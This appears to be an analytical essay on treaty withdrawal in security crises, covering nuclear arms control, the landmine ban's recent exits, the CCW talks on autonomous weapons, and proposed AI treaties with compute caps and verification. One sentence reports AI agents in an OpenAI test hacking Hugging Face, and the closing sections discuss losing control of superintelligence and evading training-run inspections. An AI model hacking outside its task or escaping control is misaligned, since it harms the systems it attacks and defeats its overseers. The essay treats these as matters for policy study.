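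Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 per cent of the agreements in her sample have withdrawal provisions. Escape clauses, which excuse a state from some obligations without its leaving, appear in 19 per cent, and some agreements have both. Only 13 agreements have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or expiry date. Koremenos thinks details such as notice periods stop states from using these rights opportunistically. This is plausible for trade, where a few months' delay can make leaving unprofitable. It is less reassuring when a state wants to leave because it expects a war, since it may accept almost any damage to its reputation.

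States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member to withdrawal. Withdrawals were still more common than lawyers had assumed, at about one every ten days since 1975.

These figures provide little information about threats to survival. A state that replaces an old labour convention with a newer one counts the same as one that leaves the NPT. The figures also exclude two-party treaties, such as those that limited American and Soviet missiles.

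### North Korea and the NPT

On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the IAEA of bias. The agency had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium and wanted to inspect two sites that the government called military. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

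In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. This time it noted that President Bush had called it part of an "axis of evil" and said the United States was planning a pre-emptive attack. It claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained, because it had served the rest ten years earlier. Many governments thought a new notice period should have begun, but that would have delayed the exit only until April.

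The parties to the NPT have never formally agreed whether North Korea is still a member. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action then. In October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, the Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. In 2009 the Council affirmed that any state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT.

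North Korea had been violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for years before it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, so fear of an invasion that year cannot explain its whole nuclear programme. It probably feared the United States, which invaded Iraq two months after the announcement, but the treaty's exit clause also let it present a bomb project already under way as a response to an emergency.

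### The ABM, INF and New START treaties

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. President Bush said the treaty prevented it from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states". The treaty bound Russia, but the threats Bush described came from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties. Those threats did not yet endanger the survival of the United States, but the treaty's withdrawal clause let Washington alone judge whether they justified leaving.

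President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. The two countries had already signed a new treaty in May to reduce their deployed strategic warheads, so the exit did not end arms control between them. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences. He made the claim 16 years later and shortly before an election, so it is rather weak evidence that the exit caused those programmes.

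The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, five years after accusing Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. American officials were also worried about China, which was not a party and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States gave six months' notice in February, and within weeks of the treaty's end in August it had tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first. In November 2024 it fired an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped the promise.

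New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, but the limits stayed in force. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining of American support for Ukraine and of Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. The treaty allowed withdrawal but did not mention suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

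Russia said it would still observe the limits. American officials later judged that it had probably stayed near the limit on warheads, though it may have gone slightly over for part of 2024. This arrangement suited Moscow because it kept American inspectors out while giving Washington a reason not to build up its own deployed forces.

The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, the only extension it allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding replacement. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a new one. A few days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

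Any restraint on the number of deployed warheads therefore became voluntary, as it had been under the unratified SALT II. It is also harder to check, because satellites cannot detect how many warheads each missile carries and both countries have spare warheads they could load. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit still apply to both countries, but neither limits the size of an arsenal.

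### The landmine ban

Small and middle-sized states negotiated the landmine ban outside the UN's usual disarmament talks, where any government could block a decision. This let them agree on a complete ban quickly, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined, so when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the ban applied to Ukraine but not to Russia.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the convention's *Final report* (2025). Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 and left the convention with 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that no humanitarian disarmament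 treaty had lost so many members before.

The five governments gave similar reasons. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, the ministers said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Estonia's formal notice, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), cites a "deteriorated security situation". The United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) shows that Lithuania compared the situation with that of 2003, when it joined the treaty. Finland's notice, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), begins with the goal of safeguarding the country's independence. The treaty requires a "full explanation", but the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* observes that this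 is not a high bar.

None of the five was at war, so they could leave the treaty after six months. Ukraine could not, because Article 20 delays a withdrawal until the end of any armed conflict the departing state is fighting in, and Ukraine has been fighting Russia or Russian-backed forces since 2014. Instead, it told the UN on 18 July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty.

*Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025) defends the suspension. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote it in a personal capacity. Ukraine reduced its stockpile of mines from 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while it was fighting. In 2016 and 2018 it also asked the other members to address aggression by a state outside the treaty, and by the lawyers' account got no response. In parliament, 299 of the 334 members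 present voted for suspension, and none voted against. In its explanatory note, the government said Ukraine meant to comply again once the threat had passed.

Ukraine relies on Article 62. In its draft law, it argued that it could not have foreseen this war when it joined the landmine ban, because it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia promised not to attack it. Its foreign ministry also said that using mines gave Russia an "asymmetric advantage" and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

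The main objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty is that the treaty was meant to apply in war. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and they cannot attach reservations. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict when it joined, even if it did not foresee this one. It also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62, which covers changed circumstances. This second argument is weaker, because Article 73 only leaves such questions open. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, might still allow a claim based on changed circumstances.

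In a Lieber Institute article, Kolb gives Ukraine's case somewhat more credit. Article 62 excludes only changes that the parties actually foresaw, not every change they could have foreseen. Ukraine may have accepted the ban on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a non-member that used mines freely. But Kolb concludes that Ukraine is still bound for now, because the law of treaties requires it to consult the other parties first. One might also argue that a right to leave includes a right to do something milder, such as suspend, but the suspension would then have to wait for peace, as withdrawal would.

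Ukraine's self-defence argument has a similar difficulty. In draft articles of 2011, the International Law Commission accepted that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that conflicts with its defence, but it made an exception for treaties whose subject matter implies that they still apply during war. A ban on using a weapon very probably falls under that exception, though the landmine ban is also a disarmament treaty that covers production and stockpiles in peacetime.

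Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected to the suspension. In December 2025, the treaty's members affirmed that it does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to keep working with them "as a State Party". The critics have the better legal argument, but no court can rule on it, and the members' meeting cannot penalise Ukraine. UN News (2025) reported that investigators had found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

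The rule against leaving during a war also has the awkward side effect of rewarding states that leave early, since a government that thinks it may need mines has to leave at least six months before the fighting starts. Finland left in peacetime, while Ukraine stayed in and now cannot lawfully leave. Kolb worries that other states will conclude that they should not join such treaties at all.

### One-sided commitments and the states that kept them

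Seven members of the landmine ban bordered Russia and were not its allies. Five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts it in full. The pattern strongly suggests that fear of Russia drove the withdrawals. But the ban never bound Russia, and Finland and Poland both joined in 2012, four years after Russia invaded Georgia. They apparently tolerated this imbalance until an attack seemed more likely.

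Suppose that membership in a treaty banning a weapon is worth 5 to a state in reputation and relations with other countries, and that having the weapon would be worth 100 if an enemy attacked. If the enemy is free to use the weapon anyway, the state does better to leave once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent (5/100). Now suppose the treaty binds the enemy too, and that leaving would release it. If the enemy's use of the weapon would do the state 80 in harm, leaving gains the state only 20 in a war, so the chance of an attack must exceed 25 per cent (5/20) before leaving is worthwhile.

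A state that fears for its survival finds a one-sided commitment harder to keep than a two-sided one, but a two-sided treaty protects it only if the other side complies. The United States concluded that Russia was not complying with the INF Treaty. New START was also two-sided, yet it expired without a binding replacement.

The weapon's usefulness also matters. Campaigners doubt that mines would do much to stop Russia. Zavorotko and Plotnikov reply that Ukrainians saw Russian minefields hold up their own offensive. That is fair evidence for minefields, but those fields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Mines also endanger the people they are meant to protect. Global Rift reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, at least 84 per cent of them civilians.

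Norway has stayed in the treaty, but its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, much shorter than Finland's, so mines would probably be less useful to it. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines. Sweden has also stayed in, though it has no land border with Russia.

The NPT is a harder test, because it bars most members from having a weapon that their enemies may already have. Ukraine has stayed in the NPT throughout the war. In October 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, but then denied that it was preparing to build any. Ukraine would probably need years to build a bomb, and trying could lead Western states to stop supplying the weapons it needs now. Egypt has also remained a member despite Israel's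 presumed nuclear weapons.

South Korea never joined the landmine ban, partly because it relies on mines along its border with North Korea, but it has stayed in the NPT despite the North's nuclear tests. American protection makes this easier. In April 2023 the United States promised South Korea a larger role in planning for a nuclear crisis, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Polls have repeatedly found that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, so whether it stays in the NPT may depend a good deal on whether they keep believing the American promise.

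## What states have accepted on military and advanced AI

In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury, tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Partly as a result, governments that wanted a ban wrote their own treaty the next year. Since 2014, CCW members have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2026 they agreed to continue these discussions until 2028 and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

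### How the consensus rule works

The CCW is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons. It has five so far, and each binds only the states that accept it. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by formally objecting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified the convention.

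The rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers would have done, whereas autonomy is harder to replace. A drone that chooses its own target can continue an attack after a jammer cuts the link to its pilot. Ukraine and Russia jam each other's drones, so both have a strong reason to want this ability.

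A state can have reasons to block negotiations on a protocol even though it would be free not to join. A new protocol would give other governments a standard by which to criticise the states outside it, and it might gradually influence customary law.

### The November 2026 conference

Estimates of support for a binding agreement vary because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour, more than 70 ready to move forward with negotiations, and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The 130 must include countries outside the convention, which has only 128 members. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a lower figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes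 those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker position. Still, if all 98 are members of the convention, they would have been enough to win a vote requiring a two-thirds majority.

The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards's summary of its working paper, the United States argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. It added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

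The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because supporters of a treaty wanted to finish a draft in one or two years, while the United States wanted five years for non-binding guidelines. The United States has a better argument about updating, since amending a protocol would again require consensus. The claim about civilians is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that aborts its attack when it detects an ambulance, but a protocol could permit those and prohibit others.

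Russia maintained that existing international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Russia also cited its own 2024 paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most of the participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

The law already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from soldiers and weigh an attack's harm to civilians against its military value, whatever the weapon. But it does not specify how much a commander must know about what a machine will attack and when. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that commanders remain accountable, because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". A more precise rule would help establish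 what commanders are accountable for.

The text was weakened in stages. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, followed them in the articles *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Date | What the draft or proposal called for |
|---|---|
| Early October | Seven countries propose 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 |
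| 23 October | Peru's ambassador proposes 30 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
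| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, Russia's delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind and also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold wants a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so who objected to what is less certain than the outcome. NPR and Jurist describe the same outcome, and NPR also reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

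The convention's expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will then decide, again by consensus. This mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, in which the members asked the group in 2023 only to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group agreed on such elements, according to a United Nations transcript, without prejudging the instrument's nature. It now has to turn them into a complete text, which supporters could take elsewhere if the CCW rejects it.

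Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result. Its value depends on whether the United States and Russia are likely to change their positions by 2028. If they are not, two years of drafting mainly delays negotiating without them.

That alternative is easier to start than to make effective. The UN General Assembly could open negotiations by a majority vote, and Løvold reports that 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. But voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. A treaty without the leading military powers would resemble the landmine ban, which several of Russia's neighbours have just left because it bound them and not Russia. Finland could hardly give up autonomous drones after reclaiming the right to use mines.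 A treaty limited to weapons that target people, as some campaigners want, would place fewer limits on states that mainly need to stop tanks and other drones.

Verification would be difficult. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look the same as one that does not, and a software update can quickly remove the need for approval. This puts autonomous weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where inspectors need such close access that they would learn too much. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty might therefore work better as a rule for how armies behave, like the ban on attacking hospitals, than as an arms control agreement based on counting weapons.

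The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading in one respect, because few governments think autonomous weapons threaten their own survival. Some, such as Ukraine's, think these weapons may help them survive. Drones are nonetheless a terrible danger to civilians. According to NPR, the UN attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, though people still control them remotely.

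### What governments have said about advanced AI

The United States and China have promised to hold talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

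In the American text, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers the new name, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than people at almost everything, which does not yet exist. So the September statement should not be read as an agreement about the dangers of such AI in particular.

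An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI system attacked a Chinese bank from servers in the United States, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the American government had ordered the attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 served a similar purpose, and neither arrangement limits what either side may build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering major military decisions and adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement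 in the written statements released after the talks.

On the same day that Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if being "involved" requires very little. An officer who orders a hundred drones to destroy any vehicles they find in a valley is involved in the decision, even though the drones select every target. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer promise, also non-binding, that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

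Other governments have gone further in their statements. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control. A UN-backed scientific panel warned the same day that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in a test run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then briefed the Security Council and called for common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. If binding rules need a crisis, as Wilkinson and colleagues argue, the hack was evidently not large enough to produce them.

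On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a promising forum because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. But its leaders' declarations are political documents and normally need every member's agreement. Unless governments decide to write a treaty, the compact will be a voluntary pledge.

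The only treaty in this group is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. EA Crux Project's *International Coordination Mechanisms* calls the convention the "first binding AI treaty" and contrasts it with non-binding texts such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024.

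The convention binds only the states that have ratified it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies.

Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A government could therefore ratify the convention and still build autonomous weapons and secretly develop superintelligence without breaching it.

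| Text | Participants | Legal status | Limits on military or advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Political agreement | None |
| Human role in military decisions, November 2026 | United States and China | Political understanding, reported orally | Vague |
| Declaration on human control, September 2026 | 22 countries | Political declaration | A principle, with no agreed way to check it |
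| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain for the G20 | No legal force | Under discussion |
| Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Council of Europe members and others | Treaty, binding once in force on states that ratify | Defence excluded and national security exempt |

Abbott and colleagues' three scales (obligation, precision and delegation) describe this list well. The convention is high on obligation but does not cover the most dangerous uses of AI. The US–China understanding covers one of those uses but is low on all three scales.

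### Proposals for an AI treaty

Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements. Most limit computing power, because training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than algorithms or ideas. Computing power is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

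In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simple agreement under which states would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed computing cap. States would also set up an international agency to enforce the ban, protect whistleblowers and prepare for emergencies.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews this and other plans and recommends a conditional treaty. Companies could still train models above the computing threshold, but only if they submitted to audits of the models, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

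The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the largest training runs and bans research that could lead to superintelligence.

| | Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Conditional treaty, 2025 | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
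|---|---|---|---|
| When development must stop | Always, above the cap | When the institutes find the risk unacceptable | Always, above the cap |
| Main limit | An agreed amount of computing power | Audits above an agreed amount | 10²⁴ operations, plus a ban on dangerous research |
| Checking | International agency and whistleblowers | Network of AI safety institutes | Registers of chips, inspections and intelligence |
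| Enforcement | Left mostly to the future agency | Power to pause development | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |

The conditional treaty requires the least at the start, so it should be the easiest to sign. A government that doubts the danger can join believing the pause will never come. But this only postpones the disagreement until the institutes have to decide whether to pause, when the models will be more valuable and stopping will mean giving up more. The treaty also needs a test that reveals the danger in time, and states would have to trust each other's institutes to apply it fairly. An American institute that paused an American company while a Chinese competitor kept working would face great pressure to reverse its decision.

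A fixed cap avoids that argument because the limit is set in advance. MIRI would set it at 10²⁴ operations, well below what was used to train GPT-4, and would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were introduced in 2022. One H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so an unregistered group of 16 would need about five years to reach the cap, while 2,000 could reach it in two weeks. The low registration limit is meant to stop cheats from using groups between those sizes. Even 200 chips, few enough to hide in an office building, would reach the cap in only about five months.

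Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on computing power. Suppose they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. A dangerous system that would take 10²⁵ operations today would then need only 10²⁴ in a little over two years. States could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would affect more ordinary users and require more intrusive inspection. MIRI proposes to avoid this by stopping research that improves algorithms. That is logical, but such research is much harder to monitor than a chip factory, because some of it can be done by one person with a notebook.

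MIRI's withdrawal rule starts like an ordinary supreme-interests clause, but with 12 months' notice instead of the three in New START. Unusually, the departing state must use those months to help the others confirm that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. If it does not, they may treat it as a threat and act against it.

This reverses the usual purpose of a notice period. Under an ordinary arms control treaty, the other parties use the notice period to rearm. MIRI thinks rearming would make things worse here, because the agreement exists to prevent a race. Governments are likely to see the drawback at once, because a real right to leave makes joining safer for a state that fears it may later need advanced AI to survive, and MIRI's draft withholds that right. Attacking a state that had withdrawn would also need a legal basis under the UN Charter.

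Under MIRI's draft agreement, enforcement would work differently against small and large states. A coalition led by the United States and China could cut off chips to almost any country, and few governments could resist that pressure. But neither of the two powers could safely use force against the other. They could therefore impose strict terms on everyone else, while the agreement between them would be fragile.

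### Faster legal routes

A treaty on superintelligence might take years, and AI is advancing quickly. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) responds to technology companies' own warnings by calling for urgent international legal work to regulate AI. Harold Koh, the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, has experience making law without waiting for a treaty.

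During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other specialists began the Oxford Process, a series of statements on how existing international law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 experts signed each one. In Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh says that several groups had been trying to develop rules but "they were all stalemated", so the lawyers did it themselves. They also plan to address AI.

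The advantage of this approach is that nobody can veto it. A statement can make an existing obligation more precise, though it can't create a new one. For example, the International Court of Justice recognised in 1949 that states have a duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers could set out what that duty requires when a government learns that a company's AI agents are breaking into foreign computers. Courts and diplomats might adopt their answer, and a government that disagreed would have to give reasons.

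Expert statements are much less useful for preventing superintelligence. No existing rule limits the size of a training run or entitles China to inspect an American data centre, so experts would have little law to clarify. Their statements could help most with incidents and military uses of AI, where law exists but governments dispute how it applies. They might also reduce the pressure for a treaty by letting governments claim that existing law is enough, as Russia and the United States already do about autonomous weapons.

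### Whether a race to superintelligence is a trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US develop AI at least as capable as people through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build such AI are reasons to avoid a race.

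1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments understand this and act in their own interests.
3. A race would therefore be extremely dangerous even for the leader. Rivals might attack before it finished, its builders might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled the system might become too powerful for democracy to survive.
4. Each government should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and will keep to it if it can be sure that the others will.

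If this is right, superintelligence is a coordination game. States would need inspection to reassure each other, but very little punishment.

The first step is in some tension with the rest. An advantage large enough to frighten rivals into attacking would also be very tempting. Stalin responded to the American atomic bomb by catching up, which suggests that a rival may not attack. But he could expect to survive until he had his own bomb. A government that expected to lose for good might take more desperate measures, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres.

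The second step is doubtful on present evidence. In Aguirre's account of one week at the UN, an American president rejected international control and 22 governments demanded it. Leaders may believe more than they admit in public, but a state that understands the danger still has to deal with states that don't.

The fourth step has a more serious problem. A race is dangerous partly because everyone hurries. If one state stops, the other no longer needs to hurry and can build superintelligence more carefully. Restraint is stable only if each state thinks that building superintelligence *alone* would also be too dangerous, which does not follow from the dangers of racing.

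An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. State A values mutual restraint at 0, winning at 100, losing to a rival at −300, and a catastrophe that destroys everyone at −1,000. If both states race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives A's expected payoff under two beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is.

| What happens | A is worried: 20% risk if one state builds, 30% in a race | A is sceptical: 5% risk if one state builds, 15% in a race |
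|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | −120 | 45 |
| Both race | −370 | −235 |
| The rival builds alone | −440 | −335 |

A government that is worried about the risk faces a coordination game, and should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 37 per cent likely to hold back too. A sceptical government faces a prisoners' dilemma and will build. The prisoners' dilemma becomes a coordination game when the risk to a state that builds alone reaches about 9 per cent (100/1,100).

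If state A fears superintelligence and state B is sceptical of the danger, B will build it, and A will then race too, even though A expects the race to be a disaster. So the argument holds only if all the states capable of building superintelligence share roughly the same fear and know that the others share it.

Katzke and Futerman could reply that haste is not the main danger. If nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than its makers, a state that builds one slowly is still likely to fail. This position is reasonable, and many AI researchers take it seriously, but it makes the case for restraint depend on a technical question that governments cannot settle by reasoning about strategy.

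They could also point out that restraining a sceptic may take very little enforcement. Suppose B agrees to stop and then cheats. If A finds out in time, it resumes its own programme, and B's gain of 45 becomes a loss of 235. Cheating is then unattractive if B thinks the chance of being caught in time is at least 16 per cent (45/280). If a head start gave B a three-in-four chance of winning the resulting race, the threshold would rise only to about 23 per cent. Inspectors would not need to be very good, and no penalty would be needed beyond A resuming its programme.

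This is probably the strongest version of the argument, and it supports much of the conclusion. Even governments that are only moderately afraid could keep an agreement with fairly light inspection. But the argument fails if the prize is large enough. If B values winning at 1,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, even an open race is worth about 148 to it, and B would prefer racing to mutual restraint however good the inspection was. A government might value victory that highly if it thought the winner would dominate the world permanently, which is roughly the first step of the argument.

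Nobody knows where the danger begins, either, and that kind of uncertainty caused most of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups to fail. AI developers approach a possible loss of control one model at a time. Suppose it will happen with one of the next 50 models, each equally likely. The next model then carries a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units, which is an expected loss of 20. If that model brings more than 20 units of military and economic advantage, a government has a reason to go ahead, and the same reasoning may lead it through most of the 50.

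States can set a cap without knowing exactly where the danger begins, because they only have to agree on a level they are confident is safe. But a cap low enough to satisfy MIRI would stop companies from training new models of a kind that people have used for years. A sceptical government would notice that loss immediately but couldn't see the benefit, so it would probably ask for a higher limit. As with the 2-degree target for climate change, a government that doubts the danger begins at the declared limit would give that limit little weight.

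Verification is more promising for advanced AI than for autonomous weapons, but still hard. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them. The difficulty is determining how the chips are used, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way of checking this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small sections of it to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. An owner who had secretly trained something else could not supply a matching record. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory to make sure none had gone missing. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the model, which should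 ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has stopped many other agreements.

The method works only if both sides trust the chips to record accurately and the inspectors to protect the samples they repeat. China would have little reason to trust a recording device in an American chip, and the Pentagon would hesitate to show anybody what its data centres are training. Existing chips don't have such devices, so inspectors would at first have to rely on cruder evidence, such as how the owners have wired the chips together and how much power they use. That might well give the 16 or 23 per cent chance of detection in the example, which would not reassure a government that expects one undetected violation to lead to its permanent defeat.
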